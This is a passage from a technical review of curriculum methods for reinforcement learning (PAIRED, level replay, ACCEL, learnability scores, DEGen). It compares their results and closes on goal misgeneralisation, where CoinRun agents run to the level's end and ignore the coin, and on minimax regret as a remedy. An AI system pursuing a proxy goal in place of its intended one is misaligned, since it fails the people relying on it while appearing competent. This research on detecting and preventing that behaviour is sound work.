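The speed bonus helps keep the mazes at a suitable difficulty. Suppose the limit is 250 steps and the protagonist fails in two mazes that the antagonist solves in 20 and 100 steps. The estimated regret is 0.93 in the short maze and 0.64 in the long one, so the designer gains more from the easier maze. Once the protagonist can solve it as quickly as the antagonist, the regret there drops to zero and the designer has to find a harder one. In the experiments, the shortest route to the goal grew longer as training went on. It did not grow longer in random mazes, and a return-minimising designer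 did not produce agents that could solve longer mazes.

This process needs some solvable mazes at the start. Dennis and colleagues also tried a designer that moved through the grid cell by cell, placing a start, a goal, a block or nothing in each. The longest routes its agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the standard designer. This is probably because an untrained designer of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, so both agents score zero and the designer gets no information about how to improve.

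### The argument from equilibrium

The theoretical case for PAIRED rests on a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Dennis and colleagues treat the designer and the antagonist as a single player who chooses a world and a policy for it. The protagonist faces this combined player in a zero-sum game whose payoff is

U(antagonist, θ) − U(protagonist, θ)

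where U is the expected return. For a fixed protagonist, the best the combined player can do is to choose the world with the largest regret and a policy that is optimal there. The payoff is then the protagonist's worst-case regret. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, the protagonist's equilibrium policy makes this number as small as any policy can.

The proof assumes that the designer and the antagonist respond *jointly* to the protagonist, which an ordinary equilibrium does not guarantee. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist can both solve every short maze and no long ones, and the designer builds only short mazes. The designer gains nothing by switching to long mazes, since both would fail, and the antagonist would gain nothing from learning to solve them because it never encounters any. The protagonist is already perfect on the mazes it gets. No player can improve alone, so this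 is an equilibrium, although the protagonist's regret in long mazes may be close to 1.

Dennis and colleagues prove only that, at an ordinary equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every world. The strength of this guarantee depends on how good the antagonist is. They tried to strengthen the antagonist by using whichever agent in a small population was currently best, but the mazes became no more complex and the agents transferred less well to new ones. Their explanation is that a changing antagonist cannot coordinate with the designer.

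Training may also never reach an equilibrium. Each player learns while the others change, and gradient learning can cycle. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, saw mild cycling in PAIRED. The designer's reward rose when it found mazes that exploited a difference between the agents, fell as the protagonist adapted, then rose again. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes a related source of instability, in which the agent's data shift whenever the choice of worlds changes, in addition to the usual shifts as its behaviour changes.

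PAIRED failed more seriously on generated race tracks. The designer found simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and training on them made the protagonist worse, until it drove badly even on easy tracks. The antagonist's score was supposed to show how well a track could be driven, but the designer could earn reward from any lasting gap between the two agents' scores.

### A weaker comparison than it seemed

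Dennis and colleagues tested agents on mazes designed by people, with 50 trials per maze. Agents trained with PAIRED solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%, or nine trials. Agents trained against a return-minimising designer solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained on random worlds solved neither.

However, the agents that trained on random worlds were at a disadvantage, because their mazes were limited to 25 blocks while the PAIRED designer could place 50. When Jiang and colleagues gave both methods the same limit, random worlds did better than PAIRED at both 25 and 50 blocks. With 50, random placement forms enough walls and dead ends to teach an agent a good deal. The early result therefore reflected the number of walls the agents had practised with more than the use of regret.

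### Replaying the most useful random worlds

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced a simpler method, which builds worlds with the ordinary random generator and chooses only which ones the agent should see again. After each episode, the algorithm scores the world by how much the agent might still learn there, and stores the highest-scoring worlds in a buffer. The score was the error in the agent's predictions of future reward. On Procgen, a collection of generated video games, combining replay with the previous leading method raised the return on held-out worlds by more than 76% over standard training.

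At the start of an episode, the algorithm either asks the generator for a new world or picks a stored one. It picks stored world i with probability

P(i) = (1 − ρ)P_score(i) + ρP_age(i)

P_score is larger for worlds with higher scores. P_age is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the world, and ρ sets the balance between the two. P_age is included because scores go out of date. A maze that was hard for the agent 10,000 episodes ago may now be trivial, and the algorithm can update its score only by running the agent there again.

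Jiang and colleagues adapted this method to regret. One of their regret estimates is the highest return the agent has achieved in a world minus the return its value network now predicts, averaged over the steps of the episode. If the agent's best return in a maze is 0.9 and the network predicts 0.3 at every step, the estimate is 0.6. The agent's own best return replaces the antagonist's, so this method doesn't require training a second agent.

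They also proved how random worlds weaken the guarantee. Suppose a share p of the training episodes comes from worlds chosen by regret and the rest from random ones, and that all returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺. At equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret is then within

2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

of the lowest that any policy can achieve. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half the episodes are random, this allowance is 1, which amounts to no guarantee. With 5% random episodes, it is 0.1. The random worlds can pull the agent towards policies that do well on shapeless layouts and badly on rare, structured ones.

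Robust prioritised level replay fixes this problem by training the agent only on replayed worlds. The agent still runs in each new random world so that the algorithm can score the world, but these runs don't update the agent's network. If half the episodes are replays, the agent learns from only half the data it collects.

The next table shows average returns after 250 million steps, with a budget of 25 blocks in training. People designed most of the test mazes. The last row covers all eight test mazes, including four not listed.

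| Test maze | Return-minimising designer | PAIRED | Random worlds | Replay | Robust replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Large corridor | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Sixteen rooms | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean of eight mazes | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Robust replay reached its mean of 0.6 with half as many updates as ordinary replay. With twice as many steps, so that both methods made the same number of updates, it reached 0.7. It also beat ordinary replay on 20 copies of Formula One tracks, again with half the updates. Adding a replay buffer to PAIRED raised its mean in the mazes from 0.2 to 0.4, the same as training on random worlds.

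Picking from random mazes works better than training a network to build difficult ones, partly because a replay buffer can switch to a different world as soon as the scores change, while a designer network changes only through small updates. The designer also receives only a single number as feedback after placing up to 50 blocks, which makes it hard to learn which blocks mattered.

Later work has improved the learned designers. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) made PAIRED perform comparably to replay methods, partly by adding a bonus that encourages the designer and agents to vary their actions. Mead and colleagues' method gives the designer more frequent feedback as it builds, and its advantage over earlier methods grows with maze size. PAIRED's early results therefore seem to reflect the difficulty of training three networks together more than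 a flaw in regret as an objective.

### Editing worlds instead of waiting for them

Replay can only choose among worlds that the generator happens to produce, and fewer of these are useful as the agent improves. To address this, Parker-Holder and colleagues developed ACCEL, which alters worlds that have already proved useful. The football search in MADRID works similarly, but TiZero's policy was frozen, while the agent in ACCEL learns between edits.

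In mazes, ACCEL starts from empty rooms and repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a high-regret maze from the buffer and train the agent in it.
2. Make a handful of random edits, such as adding or removing blocks or moving the goal.
3. Run the agent in the edited maze without training, and estimate its regret there.
4. Store the edited maze if the estimate is high enough.

The method assumes that mazes a few edits apart usually have similar regret. When that holds, editing one useful maze leads to many others, and difficulty can build up gradually. Edits also force the agent to explore. Parker-Holder and colleagues show three descendants of one maze that look alike from the agent's starting position. In the first, the agent can reach the goal by going up or left, in the second the goal is on the left, and in the third the left path is blocked.

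On held-out mazes of ordinary size, ACCEL's typical success rate was close to 100%, compared with less than 80% for robust replay. The researchers then tested the same agents in generated mazes of 51 × 51 cells, where an episode can last more than 5,000 steps. ACCEL's agents solved 53% of these mazes and robust replay's solved 25%, while the agents from every other method failed.

The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a rule they learned without being programmed to. It solves any maze whose walls are all connected, so the 53% measures how well the agents apply one rule over a long distance more than how many kinds of maze they have mastered. The rule can also lead an agent along an unnecessarily long route. Zhang and colleagues' designer learned to slow down a wall-following agent with zigzag walls, so a search for mazes that the finished ACCEL agent handles badly might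 well find similar ones.

The next table gives success rates on walking terrain for ACCEL, robust replay and ALP-GMM, an earlier method that favours terrain where the agent's performance is changing fastest. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

| Test terrain | Robust replay | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Pits | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
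| Stairs (absent from training) | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Mixed obstacles | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Extreme mixture | 1% | 2% | 12% |

ACCEL did best on every terrain, although its lead over ALP-GMM on pits was within the margin of error. Results on stairs and the extreme mixture were poor, and even the best curriculum produced walkers that failed 88% of the time on an obstacle they had never encountered. An ablation showed that editing improved results in both mazes and walking, but starting from simple worlds mattered more for walking. A walker that meets mostly impassable terrain early on may learn to stand still, because it loses 100 points for falling.

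ACCEL trains one generalist, whereas POET trains a separate specialist for each terrain. Parker-Holder and colleagues reconstructed six extreme terrains that POET's specialists had solved. Nine of the ten ACCEL agents completed at least one of the six in 100 attempts, but success rates were low. The comparison is rough because each POET specialist had to solve only one fixed terrain, while ACCEL's agents faced a new random version on each attempt.

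Replay buffers remain in use. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses worlds by learnability instead of regret, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues choose a task and a world together.

### Regret that no training can remove

A world can have high regret even when the agent has nothing left to learn from it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the end of one arm, and the agent can't see which. The agent earns 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one, so the best it can do is guess, for an average of 0. A policy made for that maze would go straight to the goal and earn 1. The agent's regret is therefore 1, and training cannot reduce it.

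If ordinary mazes offer a reward of at most 0.9, their regret cannot exceed 0.9. A search that maximises regret will keep choosing the T-mazes and leave out ordinary mazes that the agent could still learn to solve. In the experiment, robust replay with exact regret scores trained almost entirely on T-mazes, and its agents did poorly on ordinary ones.

A second experiment shows that an agent can satisfy the equilibrium guarantee and still fail at tasks it could have learned. The agent must choose among 64 levers, of which one is correct. In some worlds it can see which one, and it earns 1 for the right lever and −1 for a wrong one. In other worlds the answer is hidden and the rewards are ten times as large. Guessing in those worlds earns about −9.7 on average, and the maximum is 10, so the regret is 19.7. Regret is at most 2 when the answer is visible, so the search trains the agent almost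 exclusively on hidden answers. The resulting agent guesses hidden answers correctly one time in 64, as any agent must, but it also fails when the answer is visible. It has still minimised its worst-case regret, because no mistake it makes with visible answers can raise its regret above 19.7.

Beukman and colleagues propose to solve the game in stages. The first stage is ordinary minimax regret. The next stage removes the worlds that the search converged on and fixes the agent's behaviour for every sequence of observations that can arise in them. It then searches the remaining worlds for the highest regret, and the agent may change its behaviour only for sequences that cannot arise in the removed worlds. This repeats until no worlds are left. Beukman and colleagues prove that each stage leaves the agent's regret unchanged in the worlds already removed and cannot increase the worst-case regret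 in the rest.

In the lever task, the first stage teaches the agent to guess when the answer is hidden. The agent receives a different observation when the answer is visible, so the second stage can teach it to use the answer. The algorithm, ReMiDi, produced an agent that pulled the right lever every time it could see the answer. In another experiment, four simulated robots trained in a mixture of walking tasks and pure guessing games. ReMiDi's average walking returns ranged from 193 to 344, compared with −50 to 126 for robust replay.

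Beukman and colleagues built these experiments to contain irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. A single policy can do well across most of those mazes. Current estimates of regret are also inexact, so a search is less likely to fix on the worlds with the highest true regret. Better estimates could therefore make stalling more common. ReMiDi is hard to apply widely because it requires knowing which sequences of observations can occur in which worlds, which is easy to compute for levers but not for a robot with a camera.

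### False odds about hidden facts

Even if training doesn't stall, a curriculum can mislead an agent about how common things are. Suppose an agent must choose between two closed doors, one of which hides a prize. In actual use, the prize is behind the left door 90% of the time. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it opens the door with the prize and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Average return in use | Largest regret |
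|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.9 | 1 |
| Always right | 0.1 | 1 |
| Either door at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that always chooses the left door has no regret when the prize is on the left and a regret of 1 when it is on the right. The search therefore trains it on worlds with the prize on the right. If the agent switches to the right door, the search switches to worlds with the prize on the left. At equilibrium, the prize is behind each door in half the training worlds and the agent chooses at random, which lowers its average return in deployment from 0.9 to 0.5.

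The same distortion can make an agent misread evidence. Suppose a floorboard creaks in 20% of the worlds with the prize on the left and 80% of those with it on the right. If training uses equal numbers of each, the prize is on the right in 80% of the worlds with a creak, so the agent learns to go right when it hears one. In actual use, the prize is on the left in 69% of the worlds with a creak, because left-hand prizes are much more common. Following the creak earns 0.8 on average, while always going left earns 0.9.

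A defender of minimax regret can reply that this is what the rule is for. If nobody knows the true odds, an agent that follows the creak succeeds 80% of the time whichever door is favoured, whereas one that always goes left could fail every time. The reply is weaker when the developer knows the odds. Dennis and colleagues themselves say that environment design may be unnecessary when the designer has an accurate model of the test conditions. But a developer who knows how often the prize is on each side might still want a curriculum for the difficult corridors that lead to the doors.

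SAMPLR, a method Jiang and others proposed in 2022, is meant for this situation. According to Beukman and colleagues, it trains the agent on fictitious transitions in which the hidden facts are drawn from their true distribution. In the example, the search can still choose the corridors and even put the prize on the right. When the agent opens a door, however, the algorithm disregards the prize's position and draws a new one from the true odds, given anything the agent has observed. If the agent has heard no creak, opening the left door earns the prize nine times out of ten in training, as it would in use, so the agent learns to go left.

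The correction requires the true odds and a simulator that can compute what would have happened with a different hidden fact. It also assumes that every kind of world the agent will meet in use has some chance of appearing in training. Beukman and colleagues point out that a regret search can violate this assumption by choosing only worlds with irreducible regret. In the lever game, redrawing the hidden answer would give the agent the right odds for guessing, but would not teach it to use a visible answer if the answer is always hidden in training.

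## Do the scores pick out the right training worlds?

Replay and ACCEL choose worlds by estimated regret, so their guarantees depend on how accurate the estimates are. In 2024, researchers at Oxford tested the two most common estimates and found that both led agents to spend much of their training in worlds they could already solve.

### Two stand-ins for regret

Both estimates rely on the agent's value network, which predicts at every step how much reward the agent will still collect. Positive value loss (PVL) measures how much better the agent does than the network predicted. The prediction error at step t is

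δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward and V(sₜ) is the network's prediction in state sₜ. PVL adds up the errors from each step onwards, replaces negative sums with zero and averages over the T steps of the episode:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, 0)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count. The previous section described the other estimate, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC). With R_max for the agent's best return in that world so far, its formula is

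MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ))

Suppose an agent takes three steps in a maze where its best return so far is 0.9, and the network predicts returns of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 at those steps. For simplicity, let γ and λ both be 1. If the agent reaches the goal for a reward of 0.8, it beats the predictions by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so PVL is their average, 0.33. If it fails, it falls short of every prediction and PVL is 0. MaxMC averages the gaps between the best return and the predictions, which are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, so it is 0.43 in both cases.

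A failed run therefore lowers PVL, even though failures make regret large. Errors in the network's predictions also distort the scores. If the agent always earns 0.9 in a maze and no policy could earn more, its regret is zero, but both scores are 0.3 if the network keeps predicting 0.6. In a solvable maze that the agent has never solved, neither score can rise above zero, even though the regret may be close to 1.

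### Mastered worlds in the replay buffer

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested the scores in JaxNav, a simulation of a wheeled robot that navigates by laser range readings. For an agent trained with replay and MaxMC, they collected 2,500 random worlds spread evenly over the agent's success rates from 0 to 1. In solvable worlds, a good estimate of regret should fall as the success rate rises, but MaxMC rose slightly. PVL tended to be a little higher in worlds that the agent solved only sometimes, but it was so noisy that many worlds it had mastered scored just as high.

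Data from the replay buffers confirmed the problem. Averaged over training, agents already succeeded 84% to 97% of the time in the worlds stored by replay and ACCEL, and the median success rate was at least 95%. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network is the cause. The robot senses only what its laser can reach, so the network often cannot distinguish good positions from bad ones.

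### Learnability

They proposed scoring worlds by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, regret in a solvable world is 1 − p, which makes the two easy to compare:

| Success rate | Learnability | Regret, if solvable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The factor p is the chance that a run gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement. A world with a success rate of 0.1 has high regret but only about a third of the maximum learnability, because nine runs in ten end without a reward.

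Their method, Sampling for Learnability, periodically runs the current agent in thousands of random worlds and keeps those with the highest learnability. The agent then trains on these worlds, in some cases mixed with new random ones. The extra runs don't update the network, so they take little time on hardware that can simulate many worlds at once. In Minigrid, the standard maze benchmark, they took 2.2 seconds for every 35 seconds of training.

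The method produced more robust agents than replay, ACCEL or random worlds did, both in Minigrid and in JaxNav with one or four robots. It also beat replay and random worlds in XLand-Minigrid, where each grid world has its own rules and goal. In JaxNav with four robots, the regret-based methods did no better than random worlds.

Two further experiments support the view that the scores were at fault. Replay and ACCEL did better when they used learnability as the score instead of MaxMC. In single-robot JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues selected worlds by exact regret, 1 − p, from a set known to be solvable, and the agents did as well as those trained on worlds selected by learnability. Without the restriction to solvable worlds, this score did poorly because it favoured impossible ones.

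The exact shape of the learnability curve mattered less. Giving the same score to every world with a success rate p strictly between 0 and 1 worked less well than scoring worlds by p(1 − p), but it still beat the regret-based methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Much of the improvement therefore came from leaving out worlds that the agent always or never solved.

However, leaving out the worlds the agent never solves can also exclude worlds that are hard but feasible. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that learnability is zero for these worlds, and trains a classifier to recognise feasible worlds instead.

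Learnability can also be high when an agent succeeds only by luck. In the T-shaped maze from the previous section, the agent can only guess, so learnability stays at its maximum of 0.25 however long the agent trains. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to tasks with deterministic outcomes that are either success or failure.

### Success in the worst worlds

Researchers had usually tested such agents on a few mazes designed by people. Rutherford and colleagues considered these too arbitrary to reveal whether an agent was robust, so they also measured conditional value at risk, the success rate in each agent's worst worlds:

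1. Generate 10,000 random worlds and make sure that each is solvable.
2. Run the agent for ten episodes in each.
3. Select the α% of worlds where it did worst.
4. Run the agent again in those worlds and report the average success rate.

Suppose agent A solves all eight hand-made mazes and 99% of random ones, but always fails in the other 1%. Agent B solves the hand-made mazes 90% of the time and has a 95% chance of solving any random maze.

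| Test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hand-made mazes | 100% | 90% |
| All random mazes | 99% | 95% |
| Worst 1% of random mazes | 0% | 95% |

A's blind spot is visible only in the last row. The difference also appeared in practice in Minigrid, where most training methods did about equally well on the hand-made mazes, but learnability did clearly better than the others on the worst random ones.

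The fourth step corrects for bad luck, as rerunning the World Agent's worst track would have done. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has a 0.5 chance of solving each of 2,000 worlds and tries each one four times. It fails all four times in about 6% of the worlds and succeeds only once in 25%. The worst quarter of the worlds therefore appears to have a success rate of 0.19 instead of 0.5.

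Hand-made mazes are still useful for testing because they contain structures that random placement rarely produces. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on 1,000 random mazes and ten difficult hand-made ones. Success rates on the random mazes were close, from 95.0% for training on random worlds to 99.4% for their own method, PATH. On the hand-made mazes, PATH reached 98%, while replay and ACCEL dropped to about 80%, from nearly 98% on the random ones. The worst 1% of random mazes may not include anything like the hand-made ones, so it makes sense to report results on both.

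### Better estimates of regret

Other researchers have kept regret but tried to estimate it better. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, argue that PVL captures only errors in the value network. They add the error of a second network that predicts what the agent will observe next, and favour worlds where training seems to make other worlds easier. After the same number of updates, their agents solved 22% more mazes than ACCEL's in relative terms, using 6% more computing time. The prediction error could be misleading in a world with random events, which stay unpredictable however well the agent plays.

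Mead and colleagues turn PVL around and look for runs that go worse than the network expected. Their score, maximised negative advantage (MNA), starts from a series of forecasts of the return from step t, each made k steps later:

Bₖ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ)

The estimate of regret over n steps is the highest forecast so far minus the latest:

Gₜ(n) = max(B₀, B₁, …, Bₙ) − Bₙ

MNA averages this over different values of n, with weights that depend on λ, and over all steps of the episode. The reasoning is that, in a deterministic world, if the network correctly estimates at some point that the agent's expected return is 0.6, then a policy with a return of at least 0.6 exists, and any shortfall is regret. Real networks can overestimate the return, which is why worlds the agent has never solved score zero.

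In the three-step example, the forecasts are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. When the run fails, the final forecast is 0, which is 0.6 below the peak. When it succeeds, the final value of 0.8 is the peak.

| Score | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| PVL | 0.33 | 0 |
| MaxMC | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| MNA | 0 | 0.60 |

Unlike learnability, MNA can give a high score to a world that the agent solves only one time in ten. It also needs far fewer runs, because it doesn't require an accurate estimate of the success rate.

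### Building the maze while the agent explores it

A better score doesn't help if the generator rarely produces the right kind of world. Mead and colleagues therefore train a designer network, as PAIRED does, but theirs builds the maze during the episode, a method they call Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen). The agent sees a 5 × 5 area in front of it. Whenever this area includes cells that haven't been filled yet, the designer fills them with walls, empty space, the goal, a key or a door before the agent moves.

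The designer receives its reward in instalments, each covering the agent's steps since the designer's last decision, so it can more easily learn which of its choices made the maze hard. It also wastes no effort on cells the agent never sees. The mazes are more varied because the agent's path influences what the designer builds.

The table shows average success rates on eight hand-made mazes. In the last three columns, every test maze requires the agent to fetch a key and unlock a door, and the headings give the size of the *training* mazes.

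| Training method | No key, 13 × 13 | Key, 13 × 13 | Key, 17 × 17 | Key, 21 × 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random worlds | 0.76 | 0.52 | – | – |
| Learnability | 0.88 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Replay, PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Replay, MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Replay, MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | – | – |
| ACCEL, MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| DEGen, MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

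The choice of score made a modest difference in ordinary mazes and a large one in mazes with keys. Agents trained using replay with PVL almost never learned to use the key, probably because replay kept returning to mazes that they could solve by walking around the door. Changing only the score raised the success rate from 0.03 to 0.84.

The advantage of building mazes step by step appeared mainly at the largest size. In 17 × 17 mazes, DEGen and replay with MNA performed equally well. At 21 × 21, replay fell to 0.43 because random generation so rarely produced a maze where the key mattered, while DEGen stayed at 0.80. Training with DEGen took about four times as long as training with replay or ACCEL, so the gain may not be worth the extra time in small mazes.

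MNA was not the best score everywhere. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked cells, ACCEL solved 51% of the test puzzles with MaxMC but only 21% with MNA. DEGen solved 49%. Most random Sokoban puzzles are impossible and many of the rest are hard, so the researchers suggest that a score favouring easier worlds may help there. Learnability solved only 2%, which shows the risk of relying on a random generator that rarely produces a solvable world.

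DEGen also requires a simple link between a world's settings and what the agent sees. In a grid, the designer can fill in exactly the cells that have come into view. Working out which settings affect the current camera image is much harder in a three-dimensional game or a robot simulator.

### An agent that stops learning

Poor results may also come from the agent's network rather than the choice of worlds. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues studied this in Kinetix, a collection of generated physics tasks in three sizes. They trained agents with replay and PVL for two billion steps. In the largest tasks, PVL stayed high although success rates and learnability were low, so replay kept returning to worlds where the agent made little progress.

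Meanwhile the network deteriorated. Its weights kept growing, its internal representations became less varied, and its value predictions became worse at ranking good outcomes above bad ones. Worse predictions are especially harmful for replay, which uses them to choose worlds.

The researchers then kept the rule for choosing worlds the same and changed the learner in two ways. They capped the size of the weights, and they trained the value network to assign probabilities to ranges of return instead of predicting one number. Success rates and returns rose at all three task sizes. In the largest tasks, most of the gain came from capping the weights.

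Better scores cannot fully explain this improvement, because the same changes also helped agents whose training worlds were chosen by learnability or at random, and neither method uses value predictions. Obando-Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown that growing weights directly cause the decline.

The length of training also affected the comparison. When training on the smallest tasks was extended from two to five billion steps, the ordinary agent's return fell, while the stabilised agent's kept rising. The result of comparing two ways of choosing worlds could therefore depend on when training stops, and some apparent weaknesses of a curriculum may really be weaknesses of the learner.

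### Where random worlds remain a strong baseline

Training on random worlds works well when the generator often produces useful ones. In Minigrid mazes with at most 30 walls instead of 60, Rutherford and colleagues found little difference between random training and the more elaborate methods. Random training can also work better than choosing worlds with a poor score. In the key mazes, agents trained on random worlds had a success rate of 0.52, well above those trained by replay with either PVL or MaxMC.

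In other tasks, the difficulty of the random worlds is what matters. Gilewicz and colleagues compared 14 training methods on five simulated four-legged robots, using 350 training runs. Eight numbers describe each terrain, including the height of stairs and the width of gaps. The table shows success rates for two of the robots. "Random" means new random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, and "held-out" means structured terrain, such as regular stairs and trenches, that no method trained on.

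| Training worlds | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full range | 35% | 30% | 21% | 22% |
| Random, easy | 62% | 39% | 60% | 28% |
| Promotion by success | 62% | 46% | 60% | 43% |
| Replay, PVL | 46% | 38% | 34% | 37% |
| Replay, learnability | 45% | 41% | 31% | 45% |
| ACCEL, PVL | 54% | 45% | 55% | 38% |

Training on easy random terrain, at a tenth of full difficulty, matched or beat every scored method in the table when tested on random terrain. This test somewhat favours it because the test terrain was also fairly easy. It fell behind on held-out terrain. Learnability had no consistent advantage over PVL for these robots, although it did better on Barkour's held-out terrain.

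The most reliable method was "promotion by success", a simple rule already common in robotics. It makes a terrain harder when at least half the robots succeed on it, and easier when they cover less than half the distance they were told to walk. For each robot, the researchers ran four kinds of test and identified the methods that were not significantly worse than the best. This rule was among them in 13 of the 20 combinations of robot and test, ACCEL in 11, and random terrain from the full range in none.

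Liu and Chen's maze results also suggest that increasing difficulty gradually can matter more than the score. PATH starts with an empty room, adds up to five random blocks whenever the agent has mastered the current maze, and drops mazes that take too long to master. It can later switch to choosing worlds by PVL, but it achieved its Minigrid results before switching.

A score became useful in their experiments with a two-legged walker. Random sequences of increasingly difficult terrain worked well early on, but then produced little further improvement on terrain with pits. Choosing terrain by PVL from the start was slower at first but later overtook the random sequences, and starting with random sequences before switching to PVL gave the best results. Even so, the final agents solved only 11% of terrains drawn at random from the full range, compared with 4% for ACCEL and 1% for random training.

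Another approach is to measure the agent's progress directly instead of estimating regret. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) rewards a designer network for how much the agent improves on a fixed set of 10 to 15 evaluation worlds. When each new agent could train in only 50 worlds, this method beat ACCEL, PAIRED and random worlds. But the designer first had to learn from about 2,500 worlds, and the researchers say random generation may scale better when each world has many adjustable settings.

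## Choosing worlds that expose or prevent the wrong goal

The mazes in the last two sections mostly tested skill. An agent that failed in one had usually lost its way or had never learned to use a key. But an agent that navigates well can also fail by going to the wrong place.

### The coin experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a generated level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as competently as before.

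This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's skills carry over to new worlds but it behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one its reward expresses. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, distinguish it from specification gaming, where an agent exploits a poor choice of reward. The reward in CoinRun was correct, but getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour either. Running to the right was a proxy goal, one that calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere.

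Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell whether an agent has the wrong goal or lacks skill. It compares how well two models explain the agent's path, one in which the agent pursues some goal and one in which it follows a fixed rule without a goal. In a small grid, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. A policy that had memorised one route, and got stuck when its starting point moved, had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

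When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents ran past it far less often. The researchers did not try smaller percentages. A developer who doesn't know what the proxy goal is also can't deliberately add levels that separate it from the intended goal.

### One distinguishing world in 1,000

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked whether searching for high regret would find such worlds without anyone specifying the proxy goal. In their standard example, the intended goal is for a mouse in a maze to reach a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The proxy goal is to reach that corner.

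They classify worlds by how well policies that are optimal for the proxy goal do on the intended goal. In a non-distinguishing world, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. In a distinguishing world, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than some margin C. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing, because a mouse can run to the corner and stay there. If walls seal off the cheese, the maze is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because no policy can earn any reward for the intended goal.

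Suppose one training maze in 1,000 is distinguishing, all the mazes are solvable, and reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1. One policy always heads for the cheese but gets lost in 0.5% of runs, whatever the maze. Another always runs to the corner and never gets lost, but misses the cheese when the cheese is elsewhere. The last column of the table assumes 90% of the mazes in actual use are distinguishing.

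| Policy | Average return in training | Largest regret | Average return in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the cheese, sometimes gets lost | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| Heads for the corner, never gets lost | 0.999 | 1 | 0.1 |

The corner policy has a higher average return than the cheese policy, 0.999 compared with 0.995. But a search for the mazes with the highest regret would find one with the cheese away from the corner. The corner policy has a regret of 1 in that maze, so minimising the largest regret favours the cheese policy.

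A perfect cheese policy would score 1 on both measures of return, so exact maximisation of the average would reject the corner policy too. Real training stops somewhere short of the maximum, however, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues build this into their theorems. Let α be the share of distinguishing worlds in training, β their share in use, and ε the amount by which training may miss the best possible result. Returns lie between 0 and 1. They prove that if

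α ≤ ε

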